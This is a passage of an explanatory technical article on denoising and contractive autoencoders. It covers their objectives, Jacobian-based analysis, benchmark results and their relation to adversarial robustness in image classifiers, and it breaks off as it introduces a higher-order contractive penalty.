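# Denoising and contractive autoencoders: learned invariance and its link to robust features

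## Autoencoders, invariance and adversarial examples

Denoising and contractive autoencoders are neural networks that learn to describe data, such as images, without labels. Researchers at the Université de Montréal introduced the denoising version in 2008 and the contractive version in 2011. Both are meant to produce descriptions that barely change when the input changes in small or irrelevant ways. A denoising autoencoder learns to restore deliberately damaged inputs, while a contractive autoencoder is trained with a penalty on the derivatives of its description with respect to the input.

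Researchers returned to denoising and derivative penalties a few years later, after finding that accurate image classifiers fail on images with changes almost too small for a person to notice. They have used both as defences against such images ever since. Denoising is also used in diffusion models, which generate images, and in pretraining networks on unlabelled data. The question connecting the older work to the newer is whether a representation that hardly reacts to ordinary noise also withstands changes chosen to cause errors.

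### The autoencoder

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder f maps an input x to a vector of numbers h = f(x), which is the representation, and the individual numbers in it are features. The decoder g maps h back to something of the same shape as the input, the reconstruction r(x) = g(f(x)). In the basic form that Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, describe, each part is a single layer:

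h = s(Wx + b)

r = s′(W′h + d)

Here W and W′ are weight matrices, b and d are offset vectors, and s and s′ are functions that act on each number separately. A common choice is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to lower the reconstruction error, for instance the squared distance ‖x − r(x)‖², over the training examples. The input is its own target, so training needs no labels.

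The reconstruction is of little use in itself, since the input is already available. Researchers want h, and a low reconstruction error does not guarantee that h is useful. MNIST, for example, is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a grey-scale image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If the encoder has 1,000 hidden units (the numbers in h), 784 of them can each copy one pixel, the other 216 can go unused, and the decoder can recover the image from the copies. The error is then zero, but the network has learned nothing about digits. A sigmoid does little to prevent this, because it is almost linear when the encoder weights are small, and large decoder weights can undo the shrinking.

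Early autoencoders used a bottleneck, a hidden layer with fewer units than the input, to avoid copying. But Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020) point out in a survey that even a one-unit bottleneck allows overfitting if the encoder and decoder are powerful enough to give each training example its own index number. Related methods were also doing well with more hidden units than inputs, which was a good reason to look for another constraint. Autoencoders without a bottleneck don't always learn to copy. In *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues found that stacks of autoencoders whose layers did not shrink still generalised well, and guessed that the training procedure and a penalty on large weights had kept them from learning the trivial solution.

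### Why anyone was training layers without labels

In the mid-2000s, networks with several hidden layers were hard to train. Gradient descent, which changes the weights step by step to reduce the error, tended to end in a poor solution when it started from random weights. *Reducing the dimensionality of data with neural networks* (Hinton and Salakhutdinov, 2006) reported that deep autoencoders trained well only if the initial weights were close to a good solution.

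The solution was greedy layer-wise pretraining. This method trains the first layer alone, without labels, to represent the input. It then holds that layer fixed and trains a second layer on the first layer's output, and so on up the stack. The last step, called fine-tuning, adds an output layer and adjusts the whole network with labels. Each pretrained layer can be the encoder of an autoencoder, with the decoder discarded.

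Pretraining gave large gains for the time. On MNIST, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues got a test error of 2.4% from a network with three hidden layers and no pretraining, compared with 1.9% from a network with one. Pretraining the deep network as a stack of autoencoders cut the error to 1.4%. Pretraining each layer with labels instead gave only 2.0%, possibly because a layer trained that way discards information that later layers could have used. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, repeated the comparison with up to 400 random starting points. The error fell steadily from one hidden layer to four with pretraining, but rose after two layers without it. The team could not train five-layer networks effectively without pretraining.

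The two papers differ on why pretraining helps. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues thought that it mostly made optimisation easier, whereas Erhan and colleagues concluded that it acted as a regulariser, steering the network towards solutions that generalise better to new data. Either way, what makes a good representation had become a practical question, because whoever pretrained a layer had to choose an objective that did not depend on the eventual task, and that choice affected the final error rate.

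The practical need for pretraining was short-lived. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) reports that deep networks trained from random weights had by then reached state-of-the-art results, although pretraining still gave some advantage.

### Invariance has to be selective

One popular answer to the question was invariance. A representation is invariant to a kind of change if it stays the same, or nearly the same, when the input changes in that way. For example, a unit that detects faces should keep responding when the face tilts.

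A useful representation has to ignore some changes in the input and register others. An encoder that outputs the same vector for every input is completely invariant, but its output cannot be used to tell a 3 from an 8. An encoder that copies its input keeps that distinction but also preserves all the noise.

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, built this requirement into a score. They set each hidden unit's threshold so that, where possible, it fired on 1% of random inputs. Then they took the inputs that activated it most strongly, transformed them (by rotation, for example), and counted how often the unit still fired. The score is the firing rate on these transformed inputs divided by the rate on random inputs. A unit that fires on everything scores 1, while one that fires on 1% of random inputs and on every transformed version of its strongest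 inputs scores 100. Single-layer autoencoders trained on natural images averaged about 26 without regularisation and 32 at best, with a well-chosen penalty on large weights and a constraint that kept most units inactive. Adding layers raised the scores only modestly.

Knowing which changes to ignore is harder. The slant of handwriting can help identify the writer but should be ignored when reading a digit. Bengio, Courville and Vincent note that it is often hard to tell in advance which variations will matter, and that one set of features may have to serve several tasks. They preferred features that separate the different causes of variation while discarding as little as possible.

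### The Jacobian and its singular values

The Jacobian makes "how much does the representation change, and for which changes?" precise. It is the matrix of derivatives of every output of a function with respect to every input. Take an encoder with two inputs and two outputs:

h₁ = 1.05x₁ + 0.95x₂

h₂ = 0.95x₁ + 1.05x₂

Its Jacobian has the rows (1.05, 0.95) and (0.95, 1.05). The entries are similar, but the encoder's sensitivity depends strongly on the direction of the change. Raising both inputs by 0.1 raises both outputs by 0.2, which doubles the length of the change. Raising x₁ by 0.1 and lowering x₂ by 0.1 moves the outputs by only 0.01 and −0.01, a tenth of the original change. The factors 2 and 0.1 are the Jacobian's singular values, and the corresponding directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaled to length 1, are its singular vectors. The largest singular value is the most that the encoder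 can stretch any small change. Where a singular value is below 1, the encoder contracts, so nearby inputs that differ in that direction end up closer together.

This encoder is linear, so its Jacobian is the same at every input. If the encoder used a sigmoid, the Jacobian would vary from input to input and would describe the encoder's response only to changes small enough for a linear approximation to hold.

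An encoder with many inputs can be much more sensitive to a change in its worst direction than to a change in a random one. For example, an encoder for 784 pixels might have a Jacobian with one singular value of 2 and 783 of 0.1. A small change in a random direction spreads over all 784 singular directions, and its typical (root-mean-square) length after encoding is about 0.12 of the original. A change of the same size along the direction with singular value 2 doubles in length. The encoder would therefore seem very stable when tested with random noise.

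### The data manifold

The usual way to decide which directions should be sensitive starts from the observation that most settings of 784 pixels look like television static, and hardly any look like a digit. According to the manifold hypothesis, real data lie near a surface of much lower dimension than the input space, called the data manifold. Bengio (2012), in *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures*, adds that each class has its own manifold, with regions of very low density in between. The manifold hypothesis is a loose assumption, since the data need not lie exactly on the surface, and the surface may consist of several disconnected pieces.

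Rotating a handwritten 3 by a few degrees changes many pixels, but the result is still something a person might have written, so the change is on-manifold. Adding a little independent noise to each pixel is an off-manifold change, because it moves the image away from anything a pen produces. The two changes can be equally large when measured pixel by pixel.

Ideally, an autoencoder would have large singular values along the manifold and values near zero in all other directions. The decoder needs the digit's angle to reconstruct the image, but it doesn't need the noise. The face detector, by contrast, should ignore tilt as well as noise. A digit classifier can also ignore the angle, as long as the rotation is too small to turn a 6 into a 9.

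### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the worst direction on purpose. Given an image x, a classifier C and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that produces this label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to C(x + r) = l, with all pixel values of x + r between 0 and 1

An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used a standard optimisation routine that balances the size of the change against the classifier's loss on the wrong label. For every network and image they studied, they found a change that was hard to see and made the network misclassify the image. They called the altered images adversarial examples, meaning inputs deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong.

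On MNIST, two ordinary networks with test errors below 2% fell to 0% accuracy under changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel (again a root mean square), where 1 is the whole range from black to white. Random noise sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got half of them right. One network's adversarial changes, enlarged to 0.1 per pixel, also caused 43% errors in a second network trained on entirely different digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

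One of the models Szegedy and colleagues tested was a classifier on top of a sparse autoencoder, in which most hidden units stay near zero, rather than a denoising or contractive one. Fooling it took an average input change of 0.086, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for the ordinary networks. They thought it was the most resilient of their models, but not immune. Little can be concluded from the difference, because it is a single model and has a different number of layers from the ordinary networks.

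They also used singular values to bound how far a network can stretch a change in its input. The largest singular value of a layer's weights is the limit for that layer, and the product of these limits is a limit for the whole network. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of 2012, the limits for the eight weight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000. A small enough limit would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

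Two measures of the size of a perturbation r are common. The L2 size, which Szegedy and colleagues used, is the ordinary length of r, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single pixel. Turning two pixels of an MNIST image from black to white has an L2 size of 1.41 and an L-infinity size of 1. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.05 has almost the same L2 size, 1.40, but an L-infinity size of 0.05. A classifier can therefore be robust to small perturbations under one measure but not the other.

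Given a measure of perturbation size and a limit on it, a classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly under the strongest perturbation found within the limit. If a model classifies 98 of 100 images correctly, and a tester finds perturbations within the limit that cause errors on 90 of those 98, its robust accuracy is 8%. A better search could lower this figure but not raise it. Adversarial training uses the same measure and trains the model on such perturbed inputs.

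Denoising and contractive autoencoders came before research on adversarial examples in deep networks, although deliberate attacks on learning systems were already known. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) mentions earlier work on spam filters. The people who built these autoencoders wanted better features for classification, and they tested for that. In *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011) measured error on ordinary test images and on harder sets with rotated digits or noisy backgrounds. They also measured stability directly, by averaging the singular values of the encoder's Jacobian over many images and by computing the distance between the representations of an image and a random point on a sphere around it. The singular values show how strongly the features react in the most sensitive direction, but nobody moved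 an image in that direction to see whether its label would change. The sphere test used random points, which in 784 dimensions almost never lie in the worst direction.

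## The denoising autoencoder: restoring a corrupted input

A denoising autoencoder has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary one, but it receives a damaged input and has to output the original. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, proposed this as a way to pretrain deep networks. A network that copies its input fails, because a copy of a damaged input is still damaged. The hidden layer can therefore be larger than the input, even without a penalty on the weights.

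### Training, stacking and fine-tuning

The 2008 experiments used masking noise. For each image x, the training program picks a fixed fraction ν of the inputs at random and sets them to 0, which gives a corrupted image x̃. With ν = 25%, that is 196 of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. The encoder computes h = f(x̃), the decoder computes g(h), and gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring g(h) closer to the clean image x. The objective is:

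minimise the average of L(x, g(f(x̃))) over the weights of f and g

The average runs over the training images and over the random corruptions of each, so an image gets a new mask every time it comes up. L is the cross-entropy, which treats each pixel of the output z = g(f(x̃)) as a probability:

L(x, z) = −Σₖ [xₖ log zₖ + (1 − xₖ) log(1 − zₖ)]

A white pixel (xₖ = 1) costs 0.11 if the decoder outputs 0.9, 0.69 if it outputs 0.5, and 4.6 if it outputs 0.01.

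The corrupted input does not mark which pixels were masked. MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background, and black is 0, so masking leaves the background unchanged and turns parts of the strokes black. A black pixel inside a stroke may be masked or a real gap, and the network can only infer which from the other pixels.

A denoising autoencoder's input is corrupted only during its training. Vincent and colleagues stacked the layers by greedy pretraining, as with ordinary autoencoders, but trained each new layer to restore the features below it from randomly masked versions. They computed those features from clean images and also fine-tuned the network on clean images, so it never received a corrupted image together with its label.

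Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010) acknowledge precursors to the procedure in a longer journal paper, *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*. In 1987, Yann LeCun's doctoral thesis and a paper by Gallinari, LeCun and colleagues described training networks to restore binary patterns after flipping some of the bits at random. The aim was an associative memory, which recalls a stored pattern from a damaged version, and LeCun studied how many patterns a network could hold. The Montréal group was interested mainly in the features the network learned, rather than the restored image.

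### Why restoration should produce useful features

The argument for the method starts from redundancy in the input. Vincent and colleagues expected a good representation to capture stable structure in the form of regular dependencies among the inputs. In an image, for example, the evidence for it is spread over many pixels, so part of the image should be enough to recover the structure. People do this when they recognise a half-hidden object. A network that can fill a hole in a stroke must have learned some of the dependencies between pixels, and these should also help a classifier. The group conceded in 2010 that the argument is weaker for inputs with only a few dimensions, since the remaining inputs may contain little information about the missing ones.

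They also gave a geometric picture, based on the data manifold. Clean digits lie near the manifold, while digits with random holes usually lie farther away. Training on pairs of damaged and clean images teaches the network to project damaged points back, from improbable inputs to nearby probable ones. Points farther out need bigger steps. The representation h then works roughly like a set of coordinates on the manifold, recording where the clean image lies and dropping the damage. (Later work made the picture exact for small Gaussian noise by linking the direction of the step to the score, the gradient of the log-density.)

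A denoising autoencoder can return a corrupted input to the wrong place on the manifold. If the holes open the left side of an 8, the result may be a good 3. Vincent and colleagues saw something similar in 2010 when they encoded training digits with a three-layer stack and generated new images from the top-layer features, with some randomness at each layer on the way down. The images looked like real digits, and the network even restored a missing hole in the loop of a 6. But it sometimes broke open an 8 so that it looked like a 3. The network had not yet been trained with labels, so its training had included no information that 8s and 3s belong to different classes.

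### Classification results

The main experiment used a benchmark that Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues (2007) introduced in *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures on Problems with Many Factors*. Five of its eight tasks use MNIST digits: plain, rotated by any angle, on a background of random pixels, on patches of photographs, or both rotated and on photographs. The other three involve classifying rectangles as tall or wide (in a plain and a textured version) and white shapes as convex or not. Each task has 50,000 test images. Most have 10,000 training images, but the convex task has 6,000 and the plain rectangles task has 1,000.

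The table gives the 2008 test errors, in per cent, for networks with three hidden layers. The deep belief network was the leading alternative at the time. Its layers are pretrained as restricted Boltzmann machines, probabilistic models with hidden units that switch on and off at random.

| Task | Ordinary autoencoders | Denoising autoencoders (share masked) | Deep belief network |
|---|---|---|---|
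| Plain digits | 3.46 | 2.80 (10%) | 3.11 |
| Rotated digits | 10.30 | 10.29 (10%) | 10.30 |
| Random background | 11.28 | 10.38 (40%) | 6.73 |
| Image background | 23.00 | 16.68 (25%) | 16.31 |
| Rotation and image background | 51.93 | 44.49 (25%) | 47.39 |
| Rectangles | 2.41 | 1.99 (10%) | 2.60 |
| Textured rectangles | 24.05 | 21.59 (25%) | 22.50 |
| Convex shapes | 18.41 | 19.06 (10%) | 18.63 |

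Denoising helped most on the two tasks with photographic backgrounds, where it cut error by 6 to 7 percentage points. It made no difference on rotated digits and did slightly worse than no corruption on convex shapes, where the 95% confidence intervals of the two results barely overlap. The deep belief network was clearly the best model on random backgrounds. Vincent and colleagues later attributed this to a good match between model and task, because a restricted Boltzmann machine models noise as independent from pixel to pixel and naturally leaves it out of its hidden units.

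The figures for ordinary autoencoders came from the 2007 study, whose settings were chosen in a separate search, so some of the gap could be due to tuning. The 2010 paper is more convincing. On rotated digits with image backgrounds, Vincent and colleagues varied the masked fraction in small steps, and a wide range of levels gave better results than no masking, whether the network had one, two or three hidden layers. A new search also reduced the error on rotated digits to 9.53%, with 25% of the inputs masked, so there was a gain on that task after all.

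The benefit was small elsewhere. On the full MNIST set, with 50,000 training images, the error was 1.28% with denoising and 1.40% without, a difference within the margin of error. For classifying audio clips by musical genre, the errors were 16.02% and 16.15%, while a support vector machine (a standard classifier of the time) got 14.41% from the original inputs.

Fine-tuning had changed the pretrained features in all these networks, so Vincent and colleagues tested the features before fine-tuning by giving them to support vector machines. On rotated digits, a linear support vector machine had an error of 43.47% on raw pixels and 10.00% on the third layer's features. On digits with rotation and image backgrounds, the error of a non-linear one fell from 55.18% to 39.07%. When the same architecture had random weights, results got worse at higher layers, so the gain came from what the network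 had learned.

### Corruption levels and noise types

The weights from the pixels to one hidden unit form an image, called a filter, that shows what the unit responds to. Vincent and colleagues trained several autoencoders on MNIST from the same starting weights, with different amounts of masking. Without corruption, most filters looked like their random starting patterns, and a few detected small blobs. With 25% and 50% of the inputs masked, many more filters had a clear structure and responded to strokes and to larger parts of digits, such as loops. When only a few pixels are missing, their immediate neighbours are usually enough to restore them. *Scheduled denoising autoencoders* (2014) likewise notes that masking only a few pixels biases the representation towards dealing with local damage.

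In 2010 the group added two more kinds of corruption. Salt-and-pepper noise sets a random fraction of the inputs to either 0 or 1, and Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed number to every input. They also tried emphasis, which weights errors on corrupted inputs more heavily than errors on intact ones. Full emphasis counts only errors on the corrupted inputs.

Salt-and-pepper noise with emphasis was the best corruption on the three tasks compared, with errors of 2.48% on plain digits, 8.76% on rotated digits and 8.52% on random backgrounds, though the deep belief network did much better on random backgrounds, at 6.73%. Gaussian noise came close on the first two tasks (2.61% and 8.86%) but got 11.73% on random backgrounds, no better than an ordinary autoencoder. Choosing a corruption therefore also means choosing which variations to ignore, and a corruption that works well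 on one task can be useless on another.

### Is filling in blanks more than smoothing?

Researchers already knew that training with a little additive noise has much the same effect as a smoothness penalty. Vincent and colleagues argued that masking is different because it destroys a lot of information, and that their autoencoders learned to "fill in the blanks", which requires more than smoothness.

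For small Gaussian noise, denoising is indeed close to smoothing. Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011) work this out in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*. If the noise ε has variance σ² in each input and the loss is the squared error, then

average of ‖x − r(x + ε)‖² ≈ ‖x − r(x)‖² + σ²‖J_r(x)‖²

where J_r is the Jacobian of the reconstruction and ‖J_r(x)‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The formula omits a term that shrinks along with the reconstruction error. The added penalty discourages the reconstruction from reacting to small changes in the input. *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (2014) likewise finds that penalties of this kind are accurate only when the input noise has a small variance.

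In a linear autoencoder the formula is exact at any noise level. Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper (2018) solved this case in *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*. If the data have variance λ along one of their principal directions and the noise has variance ε, the trained network multiplies the component along that direction by λ/(λ + ε). With noise of variance 1, a component of variance 9 keeps 90% of its size, and one of variance 0.1 keeps about 9%. This is a soft version of the projection picture, since the network mostly removes directions in which the data hardly vary. Unlike ordinary weight decay (a penalty on large weights), it adapts the amount of shrinking to each direction.

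Steck (2020), in *Autoencoders that don't overfit towards the Identity*, shows that masking in a linear autoencoder is equivalent to adding a squared penalty on the end-to-end weights, scaled for each input. Take two pixels that always have the same value, and mask each with probability one half. An ordinary autoencoder can reconstruct the first pixel by copying it. After training with masking and the usual rescaling for clean inputs, the best linear network instead adds one third of each pixel's value. Half of its output now comes from the neighbour, which is the filling-in that Vincent and colleagues intended, but the other half is still a copy. Full emphasis removes the copying by reducing the weight on the pixel itself to zero and raising the weight on its neighbour to one half.

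So if masking does more than smooth, the extra effect must come from the non-linear units, and the evidence for that is experimental. Vincent and colleagues trained autoencoders with 200 hidden units on 12 × 12 patches of natural images. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, the filters became detectors of edges at particular orientations. With weight decay, the filters were only small blobs at all ten strengths tried, from 0.0001 to 1. Salt-and-pepper noise also gave edge detectors, and masking gave a mixture of edges and gratings. This is good evidence that denoising differs from weight decay, but weaker evidence that it does more than smooth, because the formula above penalizes the Jacobian of the reconstruction rather than the size of the weights. The edge detectors also don't require masking, since Gaussian noise produced them without blanking out any pixels.

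To test whether the clean target matters, Vincent and colleagues compared denoising on three of the digit tasks with simply adding corrupted images to the training data. Denoising gave clearly lower errors over a large range of noise levels, while the extra data sometimes helped slightly and sometimes hurt. Learning to restore the clean images therefore had a benefit beyond that of seeing corrupted ones.

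The experiments by Rifai and colleagues don't cleanly separate smoothing from other effects of masking. On MNIST, with one hidden layer, the encoder trained with masking had a larger average Jacobian norm than the one trained with weight decay (7.87 against 5.00, in units of 10⁻⁴) but a lower classification error after fine-tuning (1.57% against 1.68%). That would fit the view that masking does something other than flatten the encoder, though the difference in error is only 11 images out of 10,000. On a grey-scale version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, masking gave both a norm seven times smaller and a lower error (49.03% against 55.03%). It is still plausible that masking goes beyond smoothing in non-linear networks with heavy corruption.

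### What "robust" meant in 2008

Vincent and colleagues described a robust representation as one that stays almost the same when part of the input is destroyed. They used this idea to guide training but did not measure robustness. They reported no distances between the features of clean and damaged images, and no accuracy on test images with pixels masked out. The noisy backgrounds in the benchmark did not test robustness either, because the training images had the same kind of backgrounds. Their evidence for the features was lower classification error.

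As Rifai and colleagues point out, the denoising objective requires a stable reconstruction, which the encoder and decoder produce together. It doesn't strictly require stable features. The features of a damaged digit can differ from those of the clean one, as long as the decoder maps both to the same image.

The corruption was chosen at random, without a search for the most harmful change. It was also large. If a digit has 100 fully white pixels, masking 25% of the inputs removes about 25 of them, an L2 change of about 5. The adversarial changes that later made ordinary MNIST networks misclassify digits had an average L2 size of only about 1.7, but they were chosen to cause errors.

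## The contractive autoencoder: penalising the encoder's derivatives

The contractive autoencoder puts the demand for stability on the features themselves. Rifai and colleagues started from the hypothesis that the representation of a probable input should hardly change under tiny perturbations of that input. They trained an autoencoder on clean images and added a penalty on the encoder's Jacobian J_f:

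minimise the average of L(x, g(f(x))) + λ‖J_f(x)‖² over the weights of f and g

Here ‖J_f(x)‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the penalty is the sum of the squared derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel. This equals the sum of the Jacobian's squared singular values. λ sets the penalty's strength, and λ = 0 gives an ordinary autoencoder. With the penalty alone, the best encoder would output the same vector for every image, and the decoder could not reconstruct the images from it.

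### The penalty for a sigmoid layer

With 784 pixels and 1,000 hidden units, the Jacobian has 784,000 entries, and it differs from image to image. For a single sigmoid layer there is a shortcut. Hidden unit i computes hᵢ = s(aᵢ), where aᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ. The derivative of the sigmoid is s(a)(1 − s(a)), so the chain rule gives

∂hᵢ/∂xⱼ = hᵢ(1 − hᵢ)Wᵢⱼ

Squaring this and summing over all units and pixels gives

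‖J_f(x)‖² = Σᵢ (hᵢ(1 − hᵢ))² Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ²

The encoder has already computed every hᵢ, and each unit's sum of squared weights is the same for all images. The penalty therefore takes about as much computation as the reconstruction error.

A unit whose squared weights add up to 4 contributes 0.25² × 4 = 0.25 to the penalty when its output h is 0.5. At h = 0.99, the same weights contribute 0.0099² × 4, or about 0.0004, which is roughly 640 times less. A unit with an output close to 0 or 1 is saturated, meaning that it sits on a nearly flat part of the sigmoid, where small changes in the input have almost no effect on the output.

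Training can therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking weights or by saturating units. A unit that stayed at h = 0.5 would need weights 25 times smaller to match the reduction from saturation. Larger weights can even lower the penalty. Suppose the same unit has a = 1, so that h = 0.73. Multiplying its weights and offset by 5 raises a to 5 and h to 0.993. The unit's contribution to the penalty falls by a factor of 35, although the sum of its squared weights grows by a factor of 25, which weight decay would penalise heavily. The contractive penalty and weight decay are identical only for a linear encoder, which cannot saturate and whose Jacobian is W.

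Shrinking the encoder's weights can also lower the penalty without changing the information in the features, because larger decoder weights can undo the shrinking. If all units are near 0.5, dividing the encoder's weights by 100 cuts the penalty by a factor of about 10,000. Rifai and colleagues prevented this by tying the weights, so that the decoder uses the transpose of the encoder's matrix (W′ = Wᵀ). Shrinking the encoder's weights then shrinks the decoder's too, which makes the reconstruction worse.

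### Which directions stay sensitive

The penalty treats all directions in the input space alike, so only the reconstruction error can favour some over others. If the encoder's output does not change along a direction, the decoder can at best output the average position along it, and the mean squared error rises by the variance of the data in that direction. In a linear encoder with tied weights, full sensitivity to the direction removes this error but adds λ to the loss. With λ = 1, full sensitivity therefore reduces the total loss for a direction with variance 9 but increases it for one with variance 0.1.

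Rifai and colleagues expected training with this penalty to leave the encoder sensitive along the data manifold and insensitive in other directions. Neighbouring training images differ along the manifold, for example in slant or stroke width, so the representation must change with them for the decoder to reconstruct each one. A sigmoid encoder's sensitive directions can follow the manifold as it curves, because different units can saturate for different images, whereas a linear encoder is sensitive to the same directions everywhere.

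This selection depends on how much the data vary, not on the labels. The encoder can become insensitive to a small detail that separates two classes if losing that detail adds little to the reconstruction error, but it will stay sensitive to a large variation even if that variation is useless for the task.

### Classification error and the size of the Jacobian

The main comparison used networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, pretrained in different ways and then fine-tuned with labels. Rifai and colleagues chose the settings for each method that gave the lowest error on validation images after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they measured the average Jacobian norm and the share of saturated units (those with outputs below 0.05 or above 0.95). The norms below are in units of 10⁻⁴ for MNIST and 10⁻⁵ for the grey-scale version of CIFAR-10.

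| Data | Pretraining | Test error (%) | Jacobian norm | Saturated units (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Contractive | 1.14 | 0.73 | 86 |
| MNIST | Denoising, Gaussian | 1.18 | 0.86 | 18 |
| MNIST | Restricted Boltzmann machine | 1.30 | 2.50 | 79 |
| MNIST | Denoising, masking | 1.57 | 7.87 | 68 |
| MNIST | Weight decay | 1.68 | 5.00 | 13 |
| MNIST | Plain autoencoder | 1.78 | 17.5 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10, grey | Contractive | 47.86 | 2.40 | 86 |
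| CIFAR-10, grey | Denoising, masking | 49.03 | 4.85 | 81 |
| CIFAR-10, grey | Denoising, Gaussian | 54.81 | 4.94 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, grey | Weight decay | 55.03 | 34.9 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, grey | Plain autoencoder | 55.47 | 44.9 | 23 |

The contractive autoencoder had the lowest error and the smallest Jacobian on both datasets. On MNIST, it misclassified only 4 fewer images in 10,000 than the Gaussian denoising autoencoder, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Compared with the plain autoencoder, it misclassified 64 fewer images on MNIST, and its error on the photographs was almost 8 percentage points lower.

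Rifai and colleagues reported a strong correlation between the Jacobian norm and the final error. Ranking the methods by norm gives the same order as ranking them by error, except for masking and weight decay on MNIST, but the sizes of the differences match less well. On the photographs, the two kinds of denoising have nearly the same norm (4.85 and 4.94), yet their errors are almost 6 points apart. Gaussian denoising has about a seventh of weight decay's norm, but its error is only 0.22 points lower.

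Saturation better separates good from bad results on the photographs, where the two best methods saturate more than 80% of their units and the other three less than a quarter. But it doesn't separate them on MNIST, where Gaussian denoising nearly ties for first place with 18% of its units saturated. The table can't show that contraction itself lowered the error, because it covers so few models and the methods differ in more than their Jacobians. A comparison within one method gives better evidence, since adding the penalty to a plain autoencoder reduced the error on both datasets.

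Stacking gave more mixed results. Rifai and colleagues compared a stack of two contractive layers with three-layer stacks of other methods on seven tasks from the benchmark used for denoising autoencoders. The contractive stack was clearly best on plain digits (2.48% error, against 2.84% for masking), on digits with image backgrounds (15.50%, against 16.31% for the deep belief network) and on plain rectangles (1.21%, against 1.99% for masking). It roughly tied with masking on rotated digits and textured rectangles. It was worse than masking on digits with both rotation and image backgrounds (45.23%, against 43.76%).

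It also did poorly on random backgrounds, where its error of 10.90% was much higher than the deep belief network's, even though the method is supposed to ignore noise. A likely explanation is that the background pixels vary independently in every training image and are part of what the autoencoder has to reconstruct, so staying sensitive to them lowers the reconstruction error.

### Contraction at a distance and by direction

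An encoder that shrinks all distances equally has only changed the scale of its features. To be useful, the contraction should be stronger near an example than between examples. Rifai and colleagues checked this with contraction curves. They took an image from the validation set, picked a random point at distance r from it, and divided the distance between the two representations by r. The curve plots the average of this ratio over many pairs against r.

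For most methods, the ratio fell as r grew, because points farther away saturate more units. The exceptions were Gaussian denoising and the contractive autoencoder. With the contractive autoencoder, the ratio rose until r reached about the largest distance between two training examples, then fell. So the encoder compressed the neighbourhood of each image more than the space between images. Stacking two contractive layers made the contraction stronger, flattened the curve at short and medium distances, and moved the peak farther out.

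The curves average over random directions, so they do not show how the contraction depends on direction. To measure this, Rifai and colleagues computed the singular values of the Jacobian for each grey-scale photograph in the validation set, sorted them, and averaged them across photographs. The resulting spectrum fell most steeply for the contractive autoencoder, which had only a few large singular values, and next most steeply for the denoising autoencoder. Plain autoencoders had no such drop, with or without weight decay.

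They took the number of large singular values as a hint of the manifold's local dimension. The spectrum supports this only indirectly, because nobody knows the true dimension for photographs. Saturation alone would also produce a steep spectrum. If 86% of 1,000 units are saturated, only about 140 can respond strongly, and the Jacobian cannot have many more large singular values than that, whatever the manifold's dimension. Showing that the directions with large singular values are meaningful requires inspecting them or using them.

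### Stable features or a stable reconstruction

The contractive autoencoder penalises the derivatives of the encoder alone, while denoising with small noise amounts to penalising those of the whole reconstruction. One of the two reasons Rifai and colleagues gave for this choice is practical. A classifier uses the encoder and discards the decoder, so it loses any stability the decoder provided.

In their technical report, Rifai and colleagues give a second reason for penalising the encoder's Jacobian rather than the reconstruction's. The reconstruction's Jacobian is the product of the decoder's Jacobian and the encoder's. Training can reduce this product by flattening the decoder, which leaves the features as sensitive to the input as before and may make good reconstruction harder to achieve.

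The contractive penalty also has a practical advantage, because its strength λ can be changed without changing the reconstruction task, whereas adding noise in a denoising autoencoder makes the task harder. The experiments moderately support the argument. The contractive autoencoder beat the better kind of denoising by about 1.2 points on the photographs, but not by a meaningful margin on MNIST. Tied weights may narrow the gap, since a penalty on the encoder's weights then constrains the decoder too.

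### Changes that are not infinitesimal

The penalty contains only first derivatives at the training examples, so it does not directly constrain the encoder a short distance away. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, illustrated the problem with an infinitely narrow spike, whose slope is zero at the tip and infinite right beside it. A network of smooth units cannot produce a true spike, but with enough capacity it could come close.

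The unit with enlarged weights shows how. Before the change, its steepest slope at the image was 0.39, and afterwards it is 0.07. The unit is far flatter at the image itself. But moving the input by an L2 distance of 0.5 towards the unit's threshold brings h to 0.5, and there the slope has risen from 0.5 to 2.5. The penalty registers the improvement and misses the cliff, unless another training example happens to lie there. (Saturation also caused trouble in later robustness tests, where flat units can hide useful gradients from the tester.)

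One remedy is to penalise second derivatives, which measure how fast the Jacobian changes. Together they form the Hessian. For 1,000 units and 784 pixels it has about 615 million entries per image, so computing it directly is out of the question. Rifai, Mesnil and colleagues (2011), in *Higher Order Contractive Auto-Encoder*, estimated its size from random samples instead. The objective gets a third term:

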